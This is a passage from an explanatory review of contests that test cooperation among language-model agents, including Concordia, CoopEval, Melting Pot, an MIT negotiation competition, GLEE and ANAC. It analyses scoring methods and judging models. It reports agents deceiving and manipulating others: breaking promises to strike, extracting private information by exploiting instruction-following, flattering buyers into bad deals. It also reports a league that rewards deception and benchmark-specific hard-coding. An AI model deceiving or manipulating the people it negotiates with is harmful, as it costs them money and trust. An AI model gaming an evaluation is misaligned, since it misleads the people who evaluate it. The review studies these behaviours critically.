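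Nearly all the tags lowered the average agent's expected score. Persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered it by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the contest tests what they meant it to test, since agents should do worse in scenarios that require skills they lack.

However, the estimates depend on comparisons between very few situations. Haggling is the only substrate without the persuasion tag, so the estimated drop in score from persuasion depends heavily on whether agents did better in Haggling than elsewhere. Convention following appears only in Reality Show, whose other three tags are the same as those of Labor Collective Action. The estimated drop from convention following is therefore close to the difference in scores between those two substrates, which also differ in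 their stories, rules and length.

If every scenario had its substrate's tags, the regression would have to estimate eight tag effects and a starting level from five different combinations of tags, which is too few to determine them all. The three tags found only in Pub Coordination would also get about the same effect. Only one of them, coordination, is among the five tags linked to lower scores, so the organisers probably tagged at least some scenarios individually. Even so, they had only 14 scenarios, and running the same ones more often would not separate the tags' effects any better.

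The scale itself could also make a tag appear to lower scores. If a perfectly skilled agent could reach 0.71 in a strike scenario, as in the mill example, and 0.95 in a haggling scenario, the strike scenario's tags would appear to lower its score by 24 points, although the agent lacks no skill.

Pairs of scenarios that differ in only one demand would give clearer evidence. In the example of the closed pub, the game master could tell all four friends about the closure in one version and only Dev in the other. If scores were lower in the second version, hidden information would be the obvious cause.

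### Why only five entries clearly beat the baseline

Fifteen entries ranked above the baseline, rational_agent, by Elo, but Smith and colleagues found only five that scored significantly higher. Most of the others did about as well as the baseline or significantly worse.

This result comes from a second beta regression, which allows for some scenarios being harder than others:

$$\log\frac{\mu_{is}}{1-\mu_{is}} = \alpha_s + \delta_i$$

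Each scenario has its own starting level $\alpha_s$, and $\delta_i$ is agent $i$'s advantage over the baseline, whose $\delta$ is 0. For every entry, the organisers calculated the narrowest range that contains $\delta_i$ with 95% probability, given the data and the regression's assumptions. An entry is significantly better than the baseline if the whole range is above 0.

Suppose an entry's estimated advantage over the baseline is 0.10, with a range from −0.06 to 0.26. An advantage of 0.10 would raise a score of 0.43 to about 0.45. The entry is probably better than the baseline, but the data are also compatible with no difference. Elo doesn't require the range to exclude zero, so a one-point lead is enough for a higher rank. The five entries directly above the baseline led it by only 3 to 30 points, which corresponds to winning 50% to 54% of comparisons. An agent can also rank above the baseline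 by winning often and narrowly while losing a few scenarios badly.

Luck probably doesn't explain all five results. If all 25 entries had been exactly as good as the baseline, we would expect fewer than one to look significantly better by chance. Still, at least ten of the 15 higher-ranked scaffolds had no clear advantage over a simple reference agent. One possible reason is that extra steps give a small model more chances to make a mistake that later steps build on.

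### Inferring abilities from scores

The organisers also wanted to explain why particular agents did well. They used Measurement Layouts, a statistical method that infers hidden abilities from a pattern of scores. It resembles item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In a simple version of that theory, a student with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

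$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A Measurement Layout describes an agent by several abilities, such as persuasion and negotiation, rather than one, and a task by a list of its demands rather than a single difficulty.

Suppose two agents are tested on equal numbers of scenarios with and without the persuasion tag, and both average 0.45 overall. The first scores 0.60 without the tag and 0.30 with it, while the second scores 0.45 in both cases. The second agent would get the higher persuasion rating under this method.

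Smith and colleagues described the demands using only the tags that were associated with lower scores, plus markers for the substrate and for resident or visitor mode. They estimated each agent's abilities from one part of the data and used those estimates to predict the scores in the rest. Persuasion was the main ability that set the best agents apart from the baseline. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

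They published profiles only for agents whose scores the method could predict reasonably well. Their measure was

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors of the predictions}}{\text{sum of squared errors of a constant guess}}$$

where the constant guess is the agent's average score. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than the constant guess, and a negative value means worse ones. The organisers required at least 0.35 on the data they had set aside. At exactly 0.35, the typical error is still 81% of the constant guess's error ($\sqrt{0.65}$), so an error of 0.25 would shrink only to 0.20.

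This rule excludes profiles that mean little, but it also limits the findings about persuasion to the agents that passed. The listed demands do not include the background players' strategy, so an agent that adapts strongly to its partners may be hard to predict and drop out of the analysis, even though the contest was meant partly to reward adaptation. For some agents, every prediction method did worse than the constant guess.

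Measurement Layouts predicted about as well as ordinary linear regression. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, predicted better than both. It can pick up combinations of demands, for example if persuasion is harder for a lone visitor than for a majority of residents. If such combinations matter, a Measurement Layout may treat persuasion as difficult in general when it is difficult only for visitors. But XGBoost does not produce a list of abilities.

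The predictions suggest that the tags, substrates and modes carry information about performance. But Smith and colleagues do not say whether they set aside whole scenarios or only some runs of each. If they set aside only some runs, a method could predict well just by learning which scenarios are easy, and its success would be weak evidence of how an agent would do in a new situation.

### Persuasion that helps and persuasion that deceives

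The organisers define the persuasion tag as convincing others through reasoned dialogue "while maintaining cooperative intent", but the scores don't measure intent. At the mill, a worker could persuade three colleagues to strike by promising to join them, then go to work instead. The strike would still succeed, and the worker would earn 74 coins, compared with 64 for keeping the promise. A Measurement Layout fitted to these returns would give the deceiver a higher estimate of persuasion ability than a worker who organised the strike and joined it.

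The finding that the top agents stood out for their persuasiveness is therefore ambiguous, especially since at least one team set out to manipulate the other players.

Researchers could use the logs to resolve some of this. If an agent tells its friends that the river pub has closed, researchers can compare the claim with the game master's record. They can also count how often an agent that promised to strike went to work. Smith and colleagues report no such counts for the top agents.

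### What the judging model praised

A language model served as the reward model that turned outcomes into scores. The organisers also had a language model read the logs, summarise each agent's behaviour and rate its traits. The log of Maeve, the merchant with the bruised apples, illustrates the difficulty with such summaries.

Maeve, played by the agent shuqing_bossy, tells a buyer called Linnea that she paid two coins for each apple, "so I'd be willing to let them go for one and a half". This could be a bluff or a sensible sale of old stock. But a high purchase price is normally a reason to ask for more, so Gemma 2 may simply have made an arithmetic mistake.

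The judging model describes the result as a pragmatic agreement and praises Maeve's cooperative intent. That praise is appropriate only if the sale was sensible, and the summary contains no reason to prefer that explanation to the others.

The organisers probably contributed to the friendly verdict by instructing the judging model to describe each agent's negotiation style and highlight attributes such as cooperativeness, adaptability and the pace of its concessions. In another log, a merchant called Ivy Mossheart fails to make any deal. The judging model mentions this in its summary, but still finds that her approach reveals "strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent".

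The trait ratings correlated with higher returns, but this evidence is weaker because language models produced both measures, which could therefore share a bias. If both models favour agreeable language, a polite agent may get better ratings and a better score than a blunt one that made the same deal. The organisers could test for this by calculating the returns in code wherever prices and payments are on record, and by having people rate a sample of the logs, but Smith and colleagues report neither check.

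### Overfitting, few scenarios and one small model

Several participants said their agents scored much higher in the development phase than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that teams may have overfitted their agents by tuning them to features of the public scenarios that did not carry over to the hidden ones. If so, the low final scores partly reflect how teams developed their agents and are weaker evidence of a limit on what language models can do.

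Some drop is likely even without such tuning, because teams tend to keep whichever version scores best. Suppose a team submits ten versions that would all average 0.45 in the long run, and their leaderboard scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten will score about 0.53 on average, and will probably fall back towards 0.45 when the organisers run it again. The final was also harder in one respect, since some of its scenarios included partners who would not cooperate. Running the unchanged baseline on both sets of scenarios would show how much harder the final was, but the organisers do not publish that comparison.

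The fourteen scenarios came from five substrates, an average of fewer than three each. All the scenarios take place in text, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only a small part of the situations in which agents may need to cooperate. Because entrants knew the five kinds of situation in advance, the results measure how well agents handled new versions of familiar problems. An agent that did well might still struggle with a kind of problem the contest left out, such as dividing an inheritance.

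All the scores also depend on Gemma 2. The model sometimes produced no relevant output, and participants described the limits of its behaviour and reasoning as their greatest difficulty. They tried to improve its reasoning by having it work through a problem step by step, or by sampling several answers and looking for agreement.

The average of 0.426 comes from a set of scaffolds running on a small model from 2024, so it is not evidence of how well the models of 2026 cooperate. The organisers released both the held-out scenarios and the entrants' agents, but there appears to be no published rerun of those scenarios with a stronger model. Evidence about newer models comes from other tests, mostly much simpler games.

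### Newer models in simple games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, is one of the broadest of these tests. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a small Qwen model and the older GPT-4o. The models played one another in four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, although everyone would do better if all cooperated. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

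In the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. When the game is played once, a player always scores more by defecting, and the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in ways that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In their results, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the average when everyone cooperates.

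| Change to the game | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players choose once | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with longer histories | Partners change, and players also see how partners' earlier partners behaved | 0.227 |
| Reputation | Partners change, and players see their partners' past choices | 0.321 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 0.587 |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a public plan choose for them | 0.695 |
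| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their choices | 0.801 |

A contract can remove the temptation to defect. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns $3 - 2 = 1$ point, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2 points, all from the payment, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does.

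A mediator can achieve something similar by cooperating on the players' behalf if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player, so the other can't take advantage. The models proposed the contracts or mediators themselves and voted on which to use, and one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

Repeating the game discourages defection because a player who defects can lose the partner's future cooperation. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect $5 \times 2 = 10$ points each. A player who defects from the start against a partner who never forgives a betrayal gets 3 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the four remaining rounds on average, for a total of 7.

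Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and reputation with longer histories can all sustain cooperation among rational players, so the large differences in the table are informative about the models. Reputation worked worst, and the models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Selection favoured cooperative play under repetition, mediation and contracts, where the average score rose to at least 0.99. In the unchanged game, the average fell to 0.021.

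The score of 0.801 can't be compared directly with the contest's 0.426, so the two don't show that models have become twice as cooperative. The contest's scale runs from the lowest possible individual result to the highest. On that scale, mutual defection in this Prisoner's Dilemma would score 0.33 and mutual cooperation only 0.67, because a player scores 1 only by defecting against a cooperator. The games also give each player a short list of actions with known payoffs, whereas the contest's agents had to work out the rules from a conversation and a story.

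### Does stronger reasoning reduce cooperation?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them with other models in a public goods game. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With all seven in one group, each token in the pool returns about 0.23 tokens to its giver but 1.6 to the group as a whole. Agents could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another.

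| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.24 | 51% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.39 | 69% |
| o3-mini (reasoning), low effort | 9.28 | 7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning), medium effort | 11.07 | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning), high effort | 12.57 | 30% |

All the reasoning models contributed less on average than the others, but the models also differ in size and training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The three versions of o3-mini are a better comparison, and their average contribution rose with reasoning effort. But free-riding was also most common at high effort, and those agents ended up with about 37 tokens per round. Everyone would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone, so costly punishments probably used up much of what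 cooperation had gained.

The CoopEval benchmark also included versions of Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Reasoning made little difference. Both versions defected when they played a game once. With repetition, the version with reasoning scored 0.627 and the version without it 0.650. With mediation, the scores were 0.868 and 0.853. Tewolde and colleagues stress that recent models defected in one-shot games with or without reasoning. They speculate that developers now train even ordinary models on text produced by reasoning models, which could make the two kinds behave alike.

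The meaning of a model's choices also depends on its instructions. A model told to maximise its own points in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is following its instructions when it defects. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave their models no goal, so free-riding in their experiment is better evidence of what a model does by default.

Other tests have also given mixed results. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of models and prompts, using newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its agents meet repeatedly, which gives them a reason to cooperate that they would not have in a single game. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that stronger models can make the outcome worse for the group when resources are scarce.

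Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, propose that better reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated payoffs reward, so it should increase defection in some games and cooperation in others. This could reconcile much of the evidence, and the CoopEval results fit it fairly well. The newer models defected more than GPT-4o in single games, but nearly all of them earned more than it did once contracts, mediation or repetition made cooperation advantageous.

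The researchers acknowledge that their own experiment cannot test the explanation, because a design fault meant that no agent's choices affected any other agent. It did produce one odd result. In one condition, agents started with 50 units, paid 20 in each of eight periods, and had to take an average of at least 13.75 per period from a shared stock to survive. Taking more harmed no one, yet between 22% and 32% of the agents, depending on the model, took too little and went bankrupt. Downes and colleagues think the agents may have been acting out the story of a scarce common resource instead of responding to the actual rules.

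Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found a similar rigidity in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. In their game, six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool missed a target of 120, everyone lost their remaining units with probability $p$. Players who split the target equally keep 20 units each, while if nobody contributes, each keeps $40(1-p)$ on average, so the group does better by meeting the target only when $p$ is above one half.

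The five models in this test included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Playing with copies of themselves, four of the five contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and every unit they gave was wasted. When asked separately, several could identify the choice with the higher expected payoff, but this hardly changed what they did. When five scripted partners gave enough to meet the target on their own, every model still contributed something, although contributing nothing would have been the most profitable choice.

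Such habits can also leave the group short of its target. Six players who each give 2 units per round reach exactly 120, so if one stops in the last round, the pool ends at 118 and everyone risks losing their savings. Huynh and colleagues conclude that a model's success with copies of itself is no evidence that it adapts to incentives or partners. The same problem affects the contest's resident mode, where a scaffold that always cooperates out of habit could score as well as one that has worked out that cooperation is beneficial. Scenarios with uncooperative partners could distinguish the two, but Smith and colleagues do not publish each agent's results by type of partner.

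## Other competitions and what they measured

The Concordia Contest took its resident and visitor modes from the Melting Pot contest of 2023. Other organisers have since had agents bargain with one another, or with people, over prices and contracts. Each had to decide whether to reward an agent for its own gains or for everyone's, a choice that had troubled the Concordia organisers.

### The Melting Pot contest

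Like Concordia, Melting Pot is a Google DeepMind library of simulated social situations, but its players move around a grid and never speak. Entrants in the Melting Pot contest submitted programs, typically neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, to control these players. In Clean Up, one of the contest's four game environments, players collect apples from an orchard that bears fruit only while someone keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns no reward, so each player has an incentive to leave it to the others.

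*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes the library, explains why agents must be tested with unfamiliar partners. Agents that train together can adapt so closely to one another that they look skilled but fail with anyone else. To isolate this problem, the library assumes that agents already know the substrate. An entrant could practise Clean Up for weeks, and only the other players would change in the test. Concordia's final also changed the time, the place and the number of players.

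The contest's score was the average return per focal player. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a re-analysis of the submissions, explains how the organisers made scores from different substrates comparable. If the focal players earn $s$ on average, and the worst and best baselines earn $s_{\text{worst}}$ and $s_{\text{best}}$, the normalised score is

$$\frac{s - s_{\text{worst}}}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{worst}}}$$

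Suppose the baselines in Clean Up collect between 20 and 120 apples per player. A submission that collects 95 scores 0.75, and one that collects 130 scores 1.1. Any score above 1 means the submission did better than the best earlier method. This is easier to interpret than Concordia's distance from a theoretical maximum, which a cooperative agent may be unable to reach. However, a score of 1.1 could still be far below what good players would achieve.

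The score does not count apples eaten by background players, so in visitor mode a focal agent does very well by eating while the others clean. Resident mode counteracts this, because an orchard full of copies of an agent that never cleans soon runs out of apples. But an agent that cleans only when nobody else does could score well in both modes, and people who shared an orchard with it might not call it cooperative.

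Accounts of the contest's size differ. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives 672 submissions from 117 teams, while the organisers' report gives over 600 participants in more than 100 teams. The team counts are compatible. The submission and participant counts could both be right if teams averaged about five members and six submissions, but they are close enough that one may be a mislabelled copy of the other. Either way, the Concordia Contest, with 197 participants and 878 attempts, seems to have attracted fewer people who tried more often.

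Several submissions beat the baselines, but their high scores may not reflect an ability to cooperate. *Beyond the high score* re-analyzes the results using Measurement Layouts, a method that Smith and colleagues later applied to Concordia, to infer each submission's abilities from its pattern of scores. The top submissions tended to do well in scenarios that did not require prosocial abilities, and some lower-ranked ones appeared to be better at cooperating. The winner reportedly used rules hard-coded for the particular substrates.

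Hard-coding is a natural response to a test that keeps the substrate fixed. If the river is always in the same place, a programmer can tell the agent where to stand and when to clean, and the agent doesn't have to learn anything about other players. Hard-coding is more difficult in Concordia, where the agent reads the situation as text and the details change. It is still possible, because entrants knew the five kinds of situation and a rule such as "never sell below cost" works in any town.

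### Two hundred prompts and a used chair

A single score cannot separate how much the parties to a negotiation gain together from how they divide it. MIT researchers measured the two separately in a negotiation competition in February 2025. They modeled the competition on two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which experts submitted strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, which PNAS published in 2026.

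Participants submitted only a prompt, written in ordinary language. One of the shortest, called Loser, read "Be the worst negotiator possible". The competition drew 278 people from more than 40 countries, and about a fifth of them had no computer science experience. Concordia entrants had to write code for an unfamiliar library, which probably excluded most such people.

As in Concordia, all agents ran on the same small model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 2024, with a setting that kept its answers fairly predictable. The organisers put a standard sentence before each prompt, telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. In pilot tests, this sentence made agents follow their prompts more closely.

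In the final, 197 agents (by coincidence the same as Concordia's number of participants) each negotiated with every other agent twice per scenario, once in each role. This makes

$$197 \times 196 = 38{,}612$$

negotiations per scenario and 115,836 for the three scenarios. A preliminary round with 254 agents added 64,262, for a total of 180,098. Each finalist negotiated 392 times per scenario. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the rankings of the top three agents settled down after about 200.

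In the rental scenario, the results of single negotiations varied by about 1,111 points around the predictions of the researchers' statistical model. If the negotiations were independent, an agent's average over 392 of them would have a standard error of about 56 points. The agents' averages had a standard deviation of 208 points, so most of the differences between them were not due to chance. The Concordia organisers published nothing that allows a similar check.

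Vaccaro and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini partly for its low cost, but their cost estimates omit the text the model reads. With that text included, two of the three final scenarios would have cost about $94 at the prices and text lengths they report. Running the same two scenarios on the larger GPT-4o would have cost about $1,250, still cheap for a competition of this size, and would have shown whether the results depend on GPT-4o-mini.

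### How the negotiations produced a gain

In the first scenario, a buyer and a seller haggle over a used chair. The buyer can get a similar one from a shop for $120, and the shop would pay the seller $40. At a price $P$, the two gain

$$\text{seller: } P - 40 \qquad \text{buyer: } 120 - P$$

At a price of $80, the buyer and seller each gain $40. Negotiation researchers call the scenario distributive, or zero-sum, because changing the price only moves money from one to the other. But both can still lose by failing to agree, since a deal at any price produces a combined gain of $80 and an impasse produces nothing.

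The other two scenarios, a rental agreement and an employment contract, involve several issues. Suppose a tenant cares mostly about the moving date and a landlord mostly about the length of the lease:

| Issue | Worth to tenant | Worth to landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Moving date | 700 points | 300 points |
| Length of lease | 300 points | 700 points |

If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 500 points, but if each concedes the issue that matters less to them, each gets 700. Negotiation researchers call this exchange logrolling. In the competition's actual scenarios, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and each side got 500 if they reached no agreement.

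The organisers judged agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the value they created jointly, the impression they left on the other side, and the number of messages they needed. After each negotiation, the opposing agent filled in a questionnaire on topics such as fairness and satisfaction. The overall ranking balanced an agent's own gains against the questionnaire rating, so an agent could not win on gains alone.

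### What warmth and dominance changed

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and empathy, and dominance meant assertiveness in pursuing one's own interests. A prompt could be high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts independently and agreed well with the model. The team then estimated how agent $i$'s result in negotiation $j$ depended on its two ratings:

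$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 W_i + \beta_2 D_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the result, $W_i$ is warmth, $D_i$ is dominance, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else, such as the partner and luck. The table shows the published coefficients multiplied by 50, to compare a cool prompt rated 25 with a warm one rated 75. "None" means no statistically clear effect.

| Result | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
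|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain, table (preliminary round) | +$6 | −$6 | None | None |
| Own gain, chair | +$3 | None | +$3 | +$4 |
| Own points, employment | +112 | −33 | None | +28 |
| Own points, rental | +226 | −90 | None | None |
| Joint points, employment | +338 | None | None | −7 |
| Joint points, rental | +522 | None | None | −17 |

Warm agents earned more in every scenario because they reached more deals, although the terms were usually slightly worse for them. On average, 63% of rental negotiations ended in agreement. Fifty more points of warmth would raise that to about 74%, based on the paper's rounded coefficient. Each side scored about 2,730 points for a rental deal and only 500 for an impasse, so giving up 90 points to make a deal more likely was worthwhile.

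Dominance brought a better price for the chair and slightly better employment terms. It also made conversations longer, by about two messages for every 50 points. Vaccaro and colleagues link dominance with impasses, and longer conversations did end in impasse more often, but their direct estimate shows no clear effect of dominance on the deal rate in any scenario. The evidence that dominance makes partners quit is therefore weaker than the evidence that warmth keeps them talking.

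Warmth and dominance together explain 1% or less of the variation in agents' own gains across individual negotiations, where the partner, the role and chance also affect the result. The effect is substantial compared with the differences between agents' averages. In the rental scenario, the 226-point effect is slightly larger than the standard deviation of 208.

An agent's warmth helped its partner more than it helped the agent. When the researchers added the partner's ratings to the calculation, 50 extra points of warmth in the rental scenario went with 228 more points for the warm agent and 325 more for its partner. In the employment scenario, the increases were 112 and 149. This may be the competition's most useful result for anyone interested in cooperation, since warmth produced the kind of mutual gain the Concordia organisers had in mind. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it only as a check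 on their main findings.

### Why the separate measures mostly counted deals

The competition's measure of joint value was meant to show how well agents found trades like the one between the tenant and the landlord. In practice it mainly shows whether they agreed at all. Employment deals were worth about 4,290 joint points almost regardless of who made them, with a typical variation of 87, and an impasse was worth 1,000. With a deal rate of 69%, we would expect an average of

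$$0.69 \times 4290 + 0.31 \times 1000 \approx 3270$$

and the actual average was 3,267. The same calculation for the rental scenario gives about 3,815, compared with an actual 3,807. Agents that agreed nearly always found a deal of similar total value, so there was little skill in logrolling left to measure.

Satisfaction behaved similarly. After a deal, agents rated their partners around 5.6 or 5.7 on average, and this differed by at most 0.04 between the coldest and warmest possible prompts. Warm agents got better ratings overall because fewer of their negotiations failed. Three nominally separate measures in the competition thus rose and fell with the deal rate, which helps explain why warmth was associated with better results on all three.

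These ratings came from GPT-4o-mini, and people might have rated the negotiations differently. Vaccaro and colleagues had a separate AI agent read transcripts of negotiations involving people and guess how those people had rated the experience. Its guesses correlated with the real ratings at 0.576, accounting for about a third of the variation. The researchers take this as a sign that their findings extend to people. The result shows some agreement, but an agent that recognised only whether a negotiation had succeeded might also achieve a fair correlation.

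One exchange that the researchers published shows that a partner can be satisfied with a deal that goes against its interests. An agent called Therapist 2.0, rated 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, sells the chair for $126 and adds a small cushion. The buyer calls this a great compromise, although it has mentioned a similar chair in a shop for $120. Leaving aside the cushion, the buyer has lost $6 and the seller has gained $86. A friendly conversation may also have led to a poor result for one side when Maeve sold her apples in Concordia.

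Therapist 2.0 also complicates the comparison with Axelrod. Vaccaro and colleagues write that their findings strongly support his observation that "nice" strategies succeed. But Axelrod defined niceness by a strategy's actions (it was never the first to defect), whereas warmth describes how an agent is prompted to talk and relate to others. Therapist 2.0 was prompted to build rapport and to use whatever it learned to extract every drop of value. The competition also consisted of single encounters, while the prospect of meeting again was central to cooperation in Axelrod's tournaments.

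The other extreme was The Art of the Deal, an agent rated 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, whose prompt told it to win by any means. In one negotiation it refused $125 for the chair, demanded $140, and lost the buyer to the shop, giving up a gain of $85. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it.

This does not prove that warmth caused the better results, because the organisers did not assign warmth at random. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written clearer or more thorough ones. All agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be a polite assistant, which may respond to courtesy more than another model would. Jared Curhan, the MIT professor who led the work, says in Walsh's article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating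 however coldly the other behaves.

Among the 157 participants who entered both rounds, prompts became less warm and more dominant after the first round's results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure caused this. If so, a public ranking led people away from the behaviour that would have served them better, and entrants in other contests may make the same mistake if they copy what seems to be winning.

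### How NegoMate won

The overall winner, NegoMate, used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its prompt told the agent to prepare before making any offer, and the other agent could not see this preparation. The agent had to state its role, rank its objectives, judge how important each issue was, set an acceptable range and a point at which to walk away, consider what the other side probably wanted, and compare possible tactics. It then condensed this into a short plan with an opening stance, arguments, concessions, a target, a bottom line and alternatives.

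In one negotiation over the chair, NegoMate is the seller and plans to go no lower than $100. The buyer opens with $80 and they settle on $100, which gives NegoMate $60 of the $80 available to split. Despite its preparation, NegoMate makes a mistake when the buyer offers $90, replying that it accepts the offer of $100.

NegoMate came first in points earned, second in the other side's satisfaction and third in joint value. It averaged about 2,171 points in the two contract scenarios, three standard deviations above the average agent's 1,767. This lead is based on 784 negotiations; the figure of nearly 400 that MIT Sloan mentions is the number per scenario. This lead is much better supported than any in the Concordia final.

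The reason for the lead is less certain. Vaccaro and colleagues did not run the prompt without its preparation phase, and they acknowledge that they did not test such techniques systematically. Like the scaffolds for Gemma 2, these instructions might not help a newer model much.

Another entry got other agents to reveal private information by exploiting the models' tendency to follow instructions. This helped it do well at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the other agents' satisfaction, and would have ranked much higher on profit alone.

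### People and programs in the GLEE Competition

The GLEE Competition (2026), the official competition of a workshop at NeurIPS 2026, was open to people as well as agents, whereas the MIT agents met only other agents. It ran from 1 to 29 August 2026 with $6,000 in prizes. GLEE stands for Games in Language-based Economic Environments, and its three games are bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. The standings list only the best agent from each entrant's account. The organisers' own language models are listed for comparison but cannot win.

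The games come from *GLEE* (2024), an open-source framework for two-player games in which the players exchange messages. In the bargaining game they divide a sum of money, in the negotiation game they agree on the price of a product, and in the persuasion game a seller who knows a product's quality tries to get a buyer to purchase it. The seller is tempted to lie, but less so in a longer game, because a buyer who has been cheated once can stop trusting the seller.

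*GLEE* measures what each player gains and also how well the pair does together. Bargaining shows why both are useful. Suppose two players can divide $100, and every round of delay shrinks the sum by 10%. If they agree on equal shares at once, each gets $50. If one of them holds out for two rounds and wins 60%, the sum has shrunk to $81 and the tougher player gets

$$0.6 \times 81 = 48.60$$

while the other gets $32.40. The tougher player has won a larger share and still ended up with less. Someone who looked only at the shares would think that the tactic had worked.

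The framework can also vary the conditions of a game, such as by hiding information or restricting players to bare numbers. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) used public GLEE data from 13 language models, covering 80,100 games in 1,320 configurations, or about 61 per configuration. Concordia's final had only 14 scenarios. With so many configurations, researchers can change one condition at a time, which the Concordia organisers could not do with their skill tags. However, the games leave out much of what made Concordia's situations social, such as groups, gossip and a life history for each character.

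The competition's final results do not appear to have been published as of early October 2026. If enough people took part, the results should allow an informative comparison between people and agents.

### A league that rewards deception

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) is much older than any of these contests. According to ANAC (2026), it has run every year since 2010, and its aims include collecting negotiation scenarios and building common tools for evaluating strategies. Its agents don't have to use a language model. The 2026 edition had three leagues, and the organisers announced the winners on 20 August at a joint meeting of two large AI conferences in Bremen.

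Two of the leagues have fairly conventional aims. In the Supply Chain Management League, an agent negotiates for the manager of a simulated factory, and in the Human-Agent Negotiation League, an agent negotiates with a person. Agents in the human league take turns making offers, as in earlier negotiation research, but can also exchange text (Baarslag, 2026, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026*).

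The third, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), rewards an agent for the agreement it reaches and for how well it deceives its opponent. Entrants write a program that makes offers, decides which offers to accept and infers the opponent's preferences while hiding its own.

The tenant and landlord example shows why deception can help a negotiator. The tenant cares mostly about the moving date but pretends to care about the length of the lease. If the landlord believes this, the tenant can present giving way on the lease as a sacrifice, and ask for the moving date and a lower rent in return. A landlord who knew the truth would see that the tenant had given up little.

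But if the landlord does the same and pretends to care mostly about the date, the two sides are led to the wrong trade. The tenant would get the lease it wants and the landlord the date it wants, which is worth 300 points to each. Without deception they could have had 700 each, and splitting both issues would have given them 500 each. The league therefore rewards deception that can destroy the joint gains a cooperation contest depends on.

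The Automated Negotiation League is still defensible, because any agent that negotiates for a person will sometimes meet a liar, and researchers who want to build defences need good liars to test them on. The organisers are also unusually open about what the league measures. They asked for deception, so they know that a high score may reflect it. Concordia's scoring could also reward a broken promise, but the extra earnings would have counted as evidence of cooperation.

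ChangAgent leads the league's frozen season leaderboard with 5,154 points, followed by AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092 and Snake with 5,020. The leaderboard covers 25,600 negotiations among 40 agents in eight scenarios. Some of these agents did not qualify for the official competition, so the leaderboard is not the official result. Snake, for example, broke the rule on names and is not on the list of 32 agents cleared to compete. The top three scores are within 3% of one another, so the order could easily have changed in the final.

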